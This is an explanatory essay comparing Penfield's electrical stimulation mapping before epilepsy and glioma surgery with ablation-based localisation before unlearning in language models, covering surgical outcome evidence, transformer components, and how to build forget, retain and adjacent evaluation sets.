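# Penfield-style mapping before removal: can locating a capability in a neural network prevent collateral loss?

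## What the surgeon does, and what the same sequence means in a network

Surgeons use electrical stimulation mapping to find out what a patch of brain does before deciding whether to remove it. While the patient is awake, the surgeon applies a weak current to the exposed cortex, the brain's outer layer, and observes which abilities the current disturbs. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper made the technique part of a standard epilepsy operation at the Montreal Neurological Institute. Surgeons still use it when they remove tumours or epileptic tissue near the areas for speech and movement.

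Developers of artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A large language model may have detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, for example, and its developers would like to remove that knowledge without damaging what the model knows about ordinary biology. One approach, called map-then-remove here, follows the surgeon's sequence. Developers disturb parts of the network to find out which functions each part carries, then use that map to decide what to remove. Whether this can work depends on which conditions the surgery relies on and how far a network meets them.

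### The operation in Montreal

Before Penfield, surgeons mostly avoided the half of the brain that controls language. Drane, Pedersen and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and Emotional Mapping With SEEG*, attribute this to fear of causing aphasia, a loss or disturbance of language. Penfield had learned a solution from Otfrid Foerster in Breslau, who used local anaesthesia and stimulation to find the motor and sensory areas so that he could protect them while removing scar tissue that caused seizures. Penfield and his partner William Cone first used Foerster's method in North America in November 1928, on a young man who had up to 20 seizures a day, according to Vannemreddy, Stone and colleagues (2010), in *Psychomotor seizures, Penfield, Gibbs, Bailey and the development of anterior temporal lobectomy*. Jasper, in *History of the Early Development of Electroencephalography and Clinical Neurophysiology*,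 recalled hearing Penfield lecture and immediately thinking of recording electrical activity directly from the exposed cortex. In 1937 he began commuting from Providence to Montreal to try it.

The best account of the routine is *Alterations in Speech Produced by Cerebral Stimulation and Excision* (1952) by Lamar Roberts, who took over as Penfield's assistant during stimulation in 1948. The patient was under local anaesthetic, awake and able to talk. Once the cortex was exposed, Penfield stimulated it to outline the strips on either side of a groove called the fissure of Rolando. The strip in front mainly serves movement and the one behind mainly serves touch. He used the groove as the landmark for every other point. The electrode usually had two tips and delivered about 60 pulses a second, in most cases at 6 to 12 volts.

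Current applied to the motor strip moved a part of the body on the side opposite the electrode. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* relates that these movements surprised the patients, who had not intended them. When the current was applied to the sensory strip, patients reported tingling or pressure. A small ticket marked each point on the brain. Macmillan's *Mapping Cortical Functions* illustrates one operation in which the tickets carry numbers and the electrode disrupted speech at points 26, 27 and 28. Penfield also marked the points on a printed chart of the brain and outlined the tissue he cut out. The team photographed the tickets and the excision as a check on the drawing.

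Speech needed a different approach because, as Roberts found, stimulation never made a silent patient say an intelligible word. At most it produced a cry, usually a vowel. To find the speech areas, the surgeon had the patient speak and checked whether the current interfered. Patients counted, or named small pictures, beginning each answer with "that is a". Some fell silent. One jumped from 6 to 20 while counting and then went back to 9. Another could not name a picture of a foot, explained that it was what you put in your shoes, and said "foot" as soon as the current stopped. Another named a butterfly correctly and then, with the current on, called a table a butterfly too.

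Speech mapping took longer to develop than movement mapping. Robb (1946), in *A Study of the Effect of Cortical Excision on Speech in Patients*, still described interrupting speech with electrical current as preliminary work that might one day become practical.

Roberts was strict about which interruptions counted. The patient saw every picture beforehand, and the team threw out any that the patient did not name correctly and at once. Roberts discarded a result if:

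- the patient had a seizure, or the usual warning of one, during the stimulation;
- the difficulty went on after the electrode came away;
- a second stimulation of the same point had no effect;
- the recording showed an after-discharge, a burst of abnormal activity that outlasts the current.

All four rules guard against blaming one spot for a disturbance that came from somewhere else or from the brain as a whole. Surgeons now follow a similar rule. According to *Intraoperative Stimulation Mapping in Neurosurgery for Anesthesiologists*, they stimulate each site at least three times and count it as a language site only if language fails in at least two of the trials.

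A site is positive if the current disturbs the tested function there, and negative if it does not. (Surgeons also call an evoked movement a "positive" response and an interrupted task a "negative" response. Either response makes the site positive.) A negative site is a much weaker finding than a positive one. Ritaccio, Brunner and Schalk (2018), in *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of the Brain*, point out that people will notice a jerking arm whatever the surgeon is testing, but an interrupted ability shows up only if someone tests that ability. Even in the three speech areas that Roberts analysed in the left hemisphere, current disturbed speech only about half the time.

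The same difficulty affects the term "eloquent area", which surgeons use for brain tissue worth protecting because its removal causes a noticeable loss, such as of speech or movement. Drane and colleagues call eloquence a problematic concept because the right test would show that much of the cortex, and in theory all of it, does something. In practice, surgeons rank functions. Ritaccio and colleagues list the main language and movement areas as indispensable, while surgeons commonly treat a region that helps to recognise faces as dispensable, even though they can map it.

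### Finding the tissue to remove

Besides showing which tissue to protect, the electrode helped find the tissue that had to come out. Many people with epilepsy have an aura, a sensation that signals a seizure, such as a smell, a tingling arm, or a sudden sense of familiarity. Penfield thought the aura came from the first activity at the focus, the place where the seizure starts. If stimulating a point brought on the patient's own aura, he suspected that the focus was there.

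Baldwin (1952), in *Functional Representation in the Temporal Lobe of Man*, studied the records of 157 of Penfield's operations on the temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple. In every one, the surgeon stimulated the brain before the excision, while the patient was conscious and usually alert. Baldwin calls this step essential because it often reproduced the patient's aura and set off after-discharges in abnormally active areas, both of which helped locate the focus. Vannemreddy and colleagues describe another series, in which stimulation through electrodes deep in the lobe, in and around the amygdala, reproduced the habitual auras of 16 patients. This was good evidence that many of these seizures began deeper than surface recordings had suggested. According to the history article *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, stimulation helped Penfield locate the focus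 better and leave more healthy tissue in place.

Historians disagree about how much Penfield relied on electrical evidence when deciding whether to cut. Drane and colleagues say that he and Jasper relied mainly on stimulation and on spikes, the brief abnormal discharges that appear between seizures. Vannemreddy and colleagues quote the neurologist Jerome Engel's view that Penfield paid little attention to the recordings and removed only structural lesions, meaning damage a surgeon can see. They add that Penfield declined to cut where he found no visible lesion, and that about a fifth of his exploratory operations for epilepsy ended with nothing removed. But they also report that when seizures continued, he operated again on some patients and cut further into the temporal lobe to eliminate the spikes in the recordings. Most likely, Penfield used electrical evidence to decide where to look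 and sometimes how far to cut, but for years he cut only if he found a visible scar or tumour.

In one of Baldwin's cases, Penfield stimulated the right temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman, and she heard her son Frank speaking, with neighbourhood noise behind him. After Penfield removed the lobe, she could still remember both the street scene and hearing it on the operating table. The current had called up an experience from tissue that she did not need in order to recall it. Ritaccio and colleagues cite the same kind of observation as evidence that current acts on distant areas as well as on the spot under the electrode. An effect from stimulation is therefore a reason to suspect that a function depends on the stimulated tissue, but only removal shows whether it does.

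### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, works something out, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the one channel that all the layers share, and in simplified form a layer does this to it:

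x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ + m

Here x is the stream before the layer and x′ is the stream after it. Each h is the contribution of one attention head. A head selects the earlier tokens that are relevant to the current one and copies information from them. For example, it might copy a person's name to the pronoun that refers to them. The last term, m, comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, which handles each token separately. This part consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response.

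The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what every head and neuron does. They stay the same until someone alters them, while activations change with every text. An engineer can also target a direction in activation space, which is a particular pattern across the numbers in the stream. Some directions correspond to recognisable ideas, even where no single neuron does. A component is any part that an engineer can disturb or remove: a head, a neuron, a single weight or a direction.

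Ablation means switching a component off and observing what the network can no longer do. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, which deletes one term from the sum in the formula above. Ablation is the closest network equivalent to stimulating the brain with an electrode, which Ritaccio and colleagues describe as a "lesional" method. Localisation, the result an engineer hopes for, is a list of the components that a capability or piece of knowledge depends on.

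Unlearning is the removal proper. It means changing a trained network so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. The engineer has to say what should go and what should stay, and does so with examples. The forget set holds examples of what the network should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. Collateral loss is damage to functions that were meant to survive. If S(R) is the network's score on the retain set before the change and S′(R) its score afterwards, an engineer can estimate the collateral loss as

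S(R) − S′(R)

This is only an estimate, because the retain set is a sample and the figure can be zero even if removal damaged an ability outside it. The surgeon has the same problem with a negative site, which may support an ability that wasn't tested.

### How the two procedures compare

| | Brain surgery | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What should go | Epileptic focus or tumour | A capability or body of knowledge, as the forget set defines it |
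| What should stay | Speech, movement, sensation | Everything else, as the retain set samples it |
| How to disturb a part | Weak current for a few seconds | Ablation while the network processes test texts |
| What to watch | Movements, sensations, counting, naming | Scores on the two sets |
| The map | Tickets on the cortex and a marked chart | A list of components, with the change in score from ablating each |
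| The removal | Excision of tissue | A lasting change to the weights |
| **Difference:** main use of the map | To find what to spare | Usually to find what to remove |
| **Difference:** undoing the removal | Impossible | Reload a saved copy of the weights |
| **Difference:** what happens afterwards | The brain may reorganise | Nothing lasting, unless someone trains the network again |

The comparison with networks should allow for overlap between functions in the brain. Penfield's best-known picture, the homunculus, is a little man drawn along the cortex with each body part in its own place. Catani (2017), in *A little man of some importance*, reexamined the underlying data from 126 patients who had operations between 1928 and 1936, and found that the areas for different body parts overlapped heavily, with four or more sharing the same patch in some places. Rahimpour, Haglund and colleagues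 (2019), in *History of awake mapping and speech and language localization*, describe a general shift among surgeons from seeing the brain as fixed modules to seeing it as connected networks. Surgeons kept mapping, so the method evidently does not need each place to have only one function, though it does need some places to matter much more than others for a given function.

In Montreal, stimulation helped surgeons find both what to remove and what to spare, but its main use was to mark what to spare. The pattern of the seizures, the recordings and the scar also helped them decide what to remove. Most unlearning research instead looks for the components that carry the target capability, then removes or alters them.

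Suppose ablating a certain head ruins the network's answers about dangerous pathogens. That makes the head a good candidate for removal, but it doesn't show whether the head also helps with ordinary virology or French grammar. According to the Norton textbook, Penfield removed suspect tissue unless it lay near a language region. With more test runs but no new technique, an engineer can apply the same rule by scoring every ablation on both the retain set and the forget set, and keeping any component that matters much to both.

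A harder problem is that the surgeon removes diseased tissue, and a scar has an edge, whereas the engineer is trying to remove a working ability from a network with no defect. No component looks damaged, and the unwanted knowledge came from the same training as everything else. If engineers had required a visible lesion before removing anything, as Penfield did early on, they would have removed nothing in any of these operations.

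**Undoing the removal.** An engineer can save a copy of the weights, delete a component, run the tests, reload the copy and try again as often as the budget allows. Ablation can even serve as an exact rehearsal. If the planned removal is simply to switch off a head for good, then ablating that head beforehand gives the same result as the removal itself. No surgeon has that, since a few seconds of current and a missing piece of cortex are different things. (Reversibility does have a limit: once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot call back the copies.)

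One reason to draw a map before removing anything is that there are too many possible removals to try them all. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads. Ablating them one at a time takes 144 tests. But a capability may depend on several heads together, and there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of them. At a thousand tests a second, trying every combination would take about 24,000 years. The model also has 36,864 feed-forward neurons and about 124 million weights, and it is tiny by current standards. A map of single components narrows the search to groups worth trying, but it is only a guide, because two components can matter together when neither matters alone.

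The other reason is that the tests are incomplete. An engineer who tries a million removals and keeps the one with the best scores will tend to pick one whose damage the tests missed, and the more candidates there are, the more of them will pass this way. A map reduces the number of candidates before the picking starts, and it gives some reason, apart from the final score, to think that a removal hit the right target. It does not eliminate the problem, because engineers also use tests to draw the map.

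Robb wanted to know whether patients who lost their speech after surgery and recovered it did so because neighbouring cortex or the opposite hemisphere took over. Six years later Roberts concluded that a surgeon could make a limited excision in any part of the left hemisphere without causing a permanent speech defect. Roberts thought that even after the complete destruction of that hemisphere, some patients might relearn speech using the right hemisphere or structures below the cortex, while others would stay aphasic. Catani takes such recovery as a reason not to read the maps as assigning each function to one place. Recovery also complicates what counts as a mapping mistake. *Intraoperative Stimulation Mapping in Neurosurgery for Anesthesiologists* counts a positive site as a false alarm if the brain could have compensated for losing it.

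A network does not recover on its own after an engineer removes a component. Later components may partly compensate while the network processes a text, but this doesn't change the weights, so the next text starts from the same damaged network. The engineer can therefore test the result for months without it shifting. However, any collateral loss remains until someone retrains the network, and retraining may also restore the ability the engineer meant to remove.

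Map-then-remove would succeed in a network if it eliminated the target ability, as shown by tests that go beyond the forget set, and left other abilities nearly unchanged. It would also have to beat a random-site control, which applies the same removal to an equal number of randomly chosen components, because otherwise the map did not help.

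## How well stimulation mapping protects function in surgery

Most modern evidence on stimulation mapping comes from surgery for gliomas, tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells, rather than from the epilepsy operations for which Penfield used it. Gliomas infiltrate the tissue around them, and part of a tumour often lies in cortex that the patient still uses for speech, so a surgeon can destroy language even by cutting only inside the tumour. A glioma resembles unwanted knowledge in a network more closely than the scars Penfield removed did, because the tissue to remove and the function to keep can occupy the same place.

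The evidence for epilepsy is thin. Mofatteh, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Awake craniotomy for drug-resistant non-oncological epilepsy*, found only seven studies, all retrospective, covering 120 patients who had awake surgery. Seizures stopped completely in 69 of them, and lasting neurological damage was rare. But only two of the studies also included patients who had surgery asleep, and they conclude that the results do not show that awake surgery works better, or even equally well.

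### 250 operations in San Francisco

The most detailed single series, *Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008), followed 250 consecutive patients who had gliomas removed at the University of California, San Francisco, between 1997 and 2005. All but five had the tumour in the left hemisphere.

The surgeon opened the skull over the tumour and up to 3 cm of surrounding brain, and mapped without anaesthetic. Two electrode tips 5 mm apart delivered 60 pulses a second for three or four seconds, starting at 1.5 milliamps and rising to at most 6. During stimulation, the patient counted, named line drawings or read single words. The team applied the usual rule of two failures in three trials to each site and, like Roberts, watched the recordings for after-discharges.

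During the removal, the surgeon left a 1 cm margin around every positive site, whether or not the tumour reached into it.

Of the 3,281 sites that the team stimulated, 187 were positive, or 5.7%. Examinations after surgery gave these results:

| Time after surgery | Patients with a new or worse language deficit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 56 of 250 | 22.4% |
| 1 month | 24 of 250 | 9.6% |
| 3 months | 6 of 245 | 2.4% |
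| 6 months | 4 of 243 | 1.6% |

The final figure is very low for operations in and around the language areas. Scans showed no visible tumour left in about 60% of patients, a rate similar to that in other surgical series, so the surgeons did not achieve the low figure by removing less tumour.

There are some reasons to be careful with the 1.6%, though. It does not include seven patients who died of their tumours before the last examination, although the rate would be only 4.4% even if all seven had kept a deficit. The team also noted milder problems, such as saying a wrong word or sound, but did not count them as aphasia. The largest weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Sanai and colleagues compare their 3.2% overall rate of permanent neurological damage with other series in which 7 to 20% of patients were worse after 30 days. But 9.6% of their own patients had a language deficit at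 one month, which is within that range. They acknowledge that short follow-up may have made the other series look worse than they were.

### What a blank map is worth

Surgeons used to widen the opening until they found at least one positive site. That site served as a control, showing that the current was strong enough, and the patient's task sensitive enough, to reveal a language area. A lack of effects elsewhere was therefore informative. In earlier series, surgeons found such a site in 95 to 100% of cases.

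The San Francisco team dropped the requirement and used smaller openings, finding a language site in only 145 of the 250 patients. In the other 105, they removed the tumour based on negative sites alone, which surgeons call negative mapping. Negative mapping makes the operation shorter and easier on the patient, but the surgeon no longer has proof that the test would have detected a language site if the electrode had touched one.

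Sanai and colleagues give the outcomes by lobe for patients in whom a lobe's map came up blank:

| Lobe | Patients with no language site found there | Passing deficit | Permanent deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 59 of 151 | 12 | 1 |
| Temporal | 129 of 186 | 10 | 2 |
| Parietal | 48 of 61 | 2 | 0 |

A fifth of the patients with a blank frontal map temporarily lost some language. Swelling probably caused many of these twelve cases, and missed language sites probably caused some. Swelling after an operation disturbs tissue that the surgeon never touched, and it goes away within weeks. The share is also close to the 22.4% for the whole series at one week, which includes patients whose language sites the surgeons had found and spared. Sanai and colleagues say they cannot rule out having removed language sites that their tests failed to detect.

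Swelling is a less plausible explanation for the permanent deficits, and a stroke during surgery is not an obvious one either. The team scanned 38 of the patients with deficits for stroke and found signs in five, all of whom recovered. In the few patients with permanent deficits, the surgeon most likely removed tissue necessary for language from an area where stimulation had not disrupted it, or cut through fibres underneath. The rate of lasting deficits after a blank map, 1.7% for the frontal lobe and 1.6% for the temporal lobe, is no lower than the rate for the whole series. However, the numbers are tiny, and one case in 59 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 9%.

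Some sites may have been missed because the testing was sparse. The team stimulated about 13 sites per patient, while the average opening exposed 54 square centimetres of cortex, or about four square centimetres for each site tested. The electrode tips were half a centimetre apart, so a language area the size of a fingernail could lie between two negative sites. A map with no positive sites is therefore good evidence that removal will not cause lasting aphasia, but it isn't evidence that the tissue has no function.

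### Patients with mapping and patients without

To test whether mapping itself prevents harm, researchers must compare patients who had it with patients who did not. The largest such comparison, *Impact of intraoperative stimulation brain mapping on glioma surgery outcome* (De Witt Hamer, Robles and colleagues, 2012), pooled studies covering 8,091 patients. Severe lasting deficits were less than half as common with mapping. Mapped patients also had more of their tumour removed, even though their tumours more often lay in functional regions, as Al-Adli, Young and colleagues (2023) point out in *Technical Aspects of Motor and Language Mapping in Glioma Patients*.

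More recent reviews compare awake surgery with surgery under general anaesthesia. This is a slightly different question, because a surgeon can map movement in a sleeping patient by watching for muscle responses, but language only in an awake one. Sadhasivam, Velpula and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of awake mapping on extent of resection*, pooled ten studies of slow-growing gliomas. Nowacka, Śniegocki and colleagues (2026), in *Awake Craniotomy Versus General Anesthesia for Resection of High-Grade Gliomas*, did the same for fast-growing ones, with two studies that reported deficits at three months. Their search found only one randomised trial with results, *Awake craniotomy versus surgery under general anesthesia for resection of intrinsic lesions* (2007), and its result was in the opposite direction.

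| Source | Patients | Lasting deficits |
|---|---|---|
| De Witt Hamer and colleagues | 8,091 | 3.4% with mapping, 8.2% without (severe deficits only) |
| Sadhasivam and colleagues | 735 | Awake patients had about a quarter of the risk (risk ratio 0.27) |
| Nowacka and colleagues | 1,111 | 13% awake, 21% asleep |
| *Awake craniotomy versus surgery under general anesthesia for resection of intrinsic lesions* | 53, randomised | 23% awake, 14.8% asleep |

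Randomised trials normally provide the strongest evidence, but this one was very small. The percentages represent six of the 26 patients in the awake group and four of the 27 in the other. A difference of two patients is almost no evidence about which method is safer. No randomised trial has yet confirmed the benefit of awake mapping.

In the low-grade cases, Sadhasivam and colleagues found a significant difference in deficits in the long run, but not soon after the operation. This is roughly what one would expect if mapping does little to prevent swelling and bruising, which affect both groups, but spares the tissue that recovery depends on.

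All the favourable figures are open to bias because, in ordinary practice, surgeons choose who has an awake operation, and they choose people who can talk clearly, follow instructions and stay calm. Sanai and colleagues did not map patients who were confused, emotionally unstable or already had serious trouble speaking. Such patients would probably have done worse under any method, so leaving them out makes awake surgery look better than it is. Surgeons also prefer awake surgery for tumours close to the language areas, where every method does more harm, which biases the comparison the other way. Hospitals that map routinely may also have more practised surgeons. Nobody knows how large these effects are, and pooling more studies does not remove them.

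Matching helps to a degree, but researchers can match patients only on what the hospital recorded. The ASCO Post's *Neurologic and Survival Outcomes After Awake Craniotomy for Glioblastoma* describes a study that matched 134 patients who were awake during surgery with 402 similar patients who were asleep. It found fewer deficits in some awake groups, including patients over 70. The investigators planned to check their findings in a randomised trial called SAFE.

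The SAFE trial is for people with glioblastoma, the most aggressive glioma, in or near eloquent areas. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The SAFE Trial*, it compares how many patients are neurologically worse six weeks after surgery and how many have no visible tumour left. BiotechHunter's *The SAFE-Trial* lists 246 participants and a primary completion date of September 2026. No results had appeared by early December. Recruiting for such trials can be very hard. Mayo Clinic's *Awake vs. Asleep Craniotomy for Non-eloquent Gliomas* ran from 2019 to 2023 and enrolled one patient.

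Surgeons can map movement with the patient awake or asleep, and the choice may matter little. Suarez Meade (2020) pooled studies of tumours near the motor strip and found lasting deficits in 17.1% of awake patients and 3.8% of asleep patients, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups were mapped, so the result isn't evidence against mapping itself.

### Why patients with positive sites do worse

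In *Awake craniotomy for brain tumors near eloquent cortex*, Kim, McCutcheon and colleagues (2009) studied 309 patients, all of whom had mapping. The surgeons found eloquent cortex in 65% of them. Of these patients, 21% came out of surgery with worse deficits, compared with 9% of those in whom mapping found none. This difference doesn't show that mapping causes harm, because both groups had mapping.

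Kim and colleagues attribute this to distance. If the electrode finds a speech site in a small opening over the tumour, the tumour lies close to speech areas, and cutting there is dangerous with or without a map. The positive site indicates the risk but doesn't cause it. In their data, incomplete removals were also associated with worse outcomes. Leaving tumour behind can hardly injure speech within a month, but surgeons tend to stop early when they reach tissue that supports a function.

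The comparison between positive and negative patients is therefore very weak evidence about whether mapping helps. It does show that when a tumour comes within a few millimetres of a speech site, a surgeon who knows exactly where the site is may still have to choose between leaving tumour and risking speech.

### Where stimulation and removal part ways

A map can contain false negatives, which are sites where stimulation disturbs nothing but removal causes a loss, and false positives, which are sites where stimulation disturbs a function that would have survived removal. Surgeons discover false negatives by removing those sites, but they rarely discover false positives because they leave positive sites alone. Outcome studies therefore can't show how many of the 187 positive sites in San Francisco surgeons could have removed without causing a loss.

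One source of error is that current spreads. Al-Adli and colleagues describe a type of stimulation that uses a single tip and rapid pulses and reaches about 1 mm for every milliamp. If a muscle twitches at 5 milliamps, the motor fibres are about 5 mm away. Surgeons use this to estimate their distance from the fibres, and in straightforward cases they may keep cutting until 3 milliamps is enough to produce a response. On the surface of the brain, the same spread makes it harder to locate a function, since a disturbance may come from neighbouring tissue.

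Confining the current does not solve the problem. The older method, which uses two closely spaced tips and slower pulses, acts on a smaller volume of tissue. But below the cortex, it finds motor fibres only about 40% of the time, according to Al-Adli and colleagues. A response means the fibres are almost certainly there, but a lack of response is little evidence that they are absent.

The second difference is that a few seconds of current cannot show what the brain will do in the months after a removal. The standard example is the supplementary motor area, a region in front of the motor strip that helps to start movements. Removing it often leaves the patient struggling to move or speak, but the problem usually clears up. Some surgeons therefore advise against awake surgery there, because if the patient falters during the operation, the surgeon may stop too soon and leave tumour behind for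 no benefit.

*Beyond the cortex, early deficits, late recovery* (Nassor, Mousazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a Japanese series, in which four patients had tumours that had grown into a "negative motor area", where current halts movement and can stop speech. (Sites there count as positive, despite the name.) Surgeons removed the area, and all four patients had trouble producing speech, beginning during the operation. They took almost nine months on average to recover nearly completely, but all of them went back to work. Stimulation had therefore identified tissue as eloquent that the patients could mostly do without a year later. Four patients are too few to show how often this happens.

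The third difference is depth. An electrode on the surface tests the cortex under it, while a removal may also cut the bundles of fibres that run below and connect distant regions. In one study that Nassor and colleagues review, the surgeons removed part of the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle linking the frontal and temporal lobes, if the tumour involved it. Three months later, 8 of 17 of these patients scored below the normal range at naming famous faces, compared with 2 of 20 patients who kept the bundle. The surgeons did not choose these patients at random, so the tumour itself may explain part of the gap. Surgeons now often stimulate the fibres too as they cut deeper.

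### Functions that nobody tested

The face-naming result also shows that the measured rate of deficits depends heavily on the test, since a patient can pass an aphasia test and still be unable to name a well-known face. In three studies that used broader measures of language on whole groups of patients, Nassor and colleagues found lasting deficits in 0 to 5.6%.

In 1958 Penfield and the psychologist Brenda Milner published *Memory Deficit Produced by Bilateral Lesions in the Hippocampal Zone*, which describes two patients who could no longer form lasting memories after he had operated on one temporal lobe. Most people who had the same operation had no such trouble. In one of the two patients, Penfield first removed the front of the lobe, which did not harm memory. Five years later he operated again and removed the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the lobe, and the patient's memory failed.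 Penfield and Milner suspected that the hippocampus on the other side was already damaged, so he had removed the only working one. A post-mortem later confirmed this in one patient.

Asking these patients to count and name pictures could not have revealed the risk, because their speech was fine. The case also shows why a function with a backup is hard to protect. Removing one hippocampus has little effect on general memory in most patients, but it is catastrophic in someone whose other hippocampus has already failed.

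Surgeons test more functions today, but unevenly. In *An update on tests used for intraoperative monitoring of cognition*, de Zwart and Ruis (2024) reviewed 272 papers on awake operations from 2017 to 2023 and found language tests in 90.4% of them. Some teams also ask patients to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, or to mark the middle of a line, which checks attention to both sides of space. De Zwart and Ruis still see a need for tests of memory and of executive functions such as planning. In *Maximizing Tumor Resection and Managing Cognitive Attentional Outcomes*, Zigiotto, Coletta and colleagues (2025) include attention among the abilities that surgeons cannot fully map during an awake operation.

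Part of the difficulty is probably that the current can stay on for only a few seconds. That is long enough to test whether a patient can name a picture, but not whether they can recall something half an hour after learning it or organise a day's work. De Zwart and Ruis note that trouble with planning or multitasking may go unnoticed in hospital and become serious when the patient returns to a job. Specialists have also reached no consensus on which functions to test during surgery, or even on which patients need mapping, as Gerritsen, Vogelbaum and colleagues (2025) report.

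### What makes mapping work in the brain

Mapping depends first of all on language sites being compact. In the San Francisco series, patients who had any positive sites had on average 1.3 of them, each about a square centimetre, usually with negative sites in between. Their positions varied widely between patients, sometimes by several centimetres from where textbooks put them, so surgeons need a new map for every patient. The method still works if the sites are small within each patient, because the surgeon can avoid them and still remove a lot of tissue.

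The 1 cm margin works because the brain is laid out in space. If the electrode was slightly off, the current spread, or the true site is a little larger than the tested spot, the error is likely to be a few millimetres, and the margin covers it. The neurons in a transformer layer are listed in arbitrary order, so sparing those on either side of an important one would be no better than sparing any others.

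Surgeons also continue testing while they cut. The patient keeps talking or moving, and the team can check the motor pathways every 30 seconds by stimulating the motor cortex and measuring the response in the muscles. A drop of more than half in that response is a warning, but it may be a false one, since the brain can sag away from the electrode as the tumour comes out. Al-Adli and colleagues report that permanent deficits are more likely if a function fails during surgery and does not come back, and the surgeon carries on anyway.

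In Kim and colleagues' study of 309 patients, 64 developed a deficit during the operation, and 25 of those 64 (39%) were worse a month later. Of the 245 who had no deficit during the operation, 27 (11%) were worse at one month. A deficit during surgery was therefore an informative warning, but just over half of the patients who were worse at one month had not had one.

The last condition is recovery, which contributes more to the good results than is clear from the headline figures. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Awake craniotomy for resection of supratentorial glioblastoma*, pooled five small studies with 62 patients and estimated that 34.5% had a neurological deficit in the first three months and 1.9% after that. Some of this drop comes from swelling going down, and some may come from other parts of the brain taking over, which would mean that the surgeon did remove working tissue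 but the patient recovered anyway.

The San Francisco deficit rates don't carry over directly to a neural network, which neither swells nor reorganises by itself. The six-month rate of 1.6% understates the map's errors because patients had months to heal. At one week the rate was 22.4%, which overstates them because it includes harm from swelling and from handling the brain during surgery. The map's own error rate lies somewhere between the two, and the surgical data cannot narrow the range further.

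## Choosing the target, the functions to protect and the tests

The map depends on the forget and retain sets, so if the engineer chooses those examples badly, it will point to the wrong components.

### Examples, facts and capabilities

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for removing very different things. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports targets in the literature that include single training records, facts about a person, and capabilities such as using a particular tool.

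Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that these goals belong to two separate problems. Untraining removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their narrower sense of the word, removes everything those examples represent, including what the model learned from similar examples that nobody listed. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, S* for every training example that shows the unwanted behaviour, and A(D) for the model that results from training on D. The ideal results are then

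untraining: A(D without S)

unlearning: A(D without S*)

Suppose a company trained an image model on 5,000 photographs of cats, and a user withdraws ten ordinary ones. A model retrained without those ten would still recognise the cats in them, because it would have learned from the other 4,990. Perfect untraining would match that retrained model, so it changes almost nothing. Memorised examples are an exception. If one photograph of a cat was labelled "chair", the model answers "chair" only because it trained on that photograph, so untraining should change the answer. If the aim is instead a model that cannot recognise cats at all, the ten photographs are only a sample of what it must stop recognising, and the engineer has to change the model a great deal.

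Untraining and removing dangerous knowledge need different evidence. A common check for untraining is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's responses whether a given example was in its training data. It is a poor check on dangerous knowledge, because a model could lose every trace of the listed documents and still have the same knowledge from other documents.

Capabilities are the hardest targets to define. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours that come from an identifiable part of the training data. This excludes detecting edges in images, which draws on so many kinds of example that there is no natural set to leave out. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues see a similar difficulty with bioweapons, because it is hard to say where permissible biology ends or which documents taught the model the impermissible part. A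 language model can also infer things that no document stated, so an attacker's success in extracting something doesn't always mean that removal failed.

| Target | Example | Perfect result | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Ten photographs that a user withdraws | A model retrained without them | Comparison with a retrained model; membership inference |
| A body of facts | Everything about one person | A model that never saw any text on the subject | Reworded and indirect questions; relearning |
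| A capability | Making a pathogen more dangerous | Often undefined | New tasks that need the capability; relearning |

Indirect questions matter because a model that fails direct questions about a fact can still know it. In *ShadowBench* (2026), several methods made a Qwen model very bad at direct recall of facts about Elon Musk, but it still got 58 to 69% of the indirect questions right. On one about the Hyperloop, the model named Musk in its written reasoning and used the name to reach the correct answer, Neuralink. A Llama model forgot more, but mainly through broad damage, and its accuracy on neighbouring knowledge fell to 48.4%.

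Map-then-remove is mostly meant for facts and capabilities. But the cleanest experiments remove the influence of particular training examples from small models, because it is practical to retrain a small model without those examples and compare the two results.

### Building an adjacent set

A retain set is usually mostly material far from the target, such as Wikipedia articles or general exam questions. A model that has lost its knowledge of pathogens will probably still do well on articles about cathedrals, even if it can no longer explain how a vaccine works. Engineers therefore also need an adjacent set of examples that are close in subject to the forget set but that the model should still get right.

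Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, built such a set for WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Their forget set consists of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The adjacent set contains questions on virology, college biology and computer security from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The rest of MMLU is a generic set.

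They give three criteria for a good adjacent set:

- **No overlap with the target.** If an adjacent question needs information that the engineer wants gone, a wrong answer is a success. No program can check this, so a person has to decide where the line is.
- **Room to fall.** With four options, guessing gives 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.5% on the adjacent biology questions before any removal, but Zephyr-7B scored only 52.5%, so damage would be harder to see in Zephyr.
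- **Closeness inside the network.** The adjacent texts should depend on many of the same weights as the forget texts.

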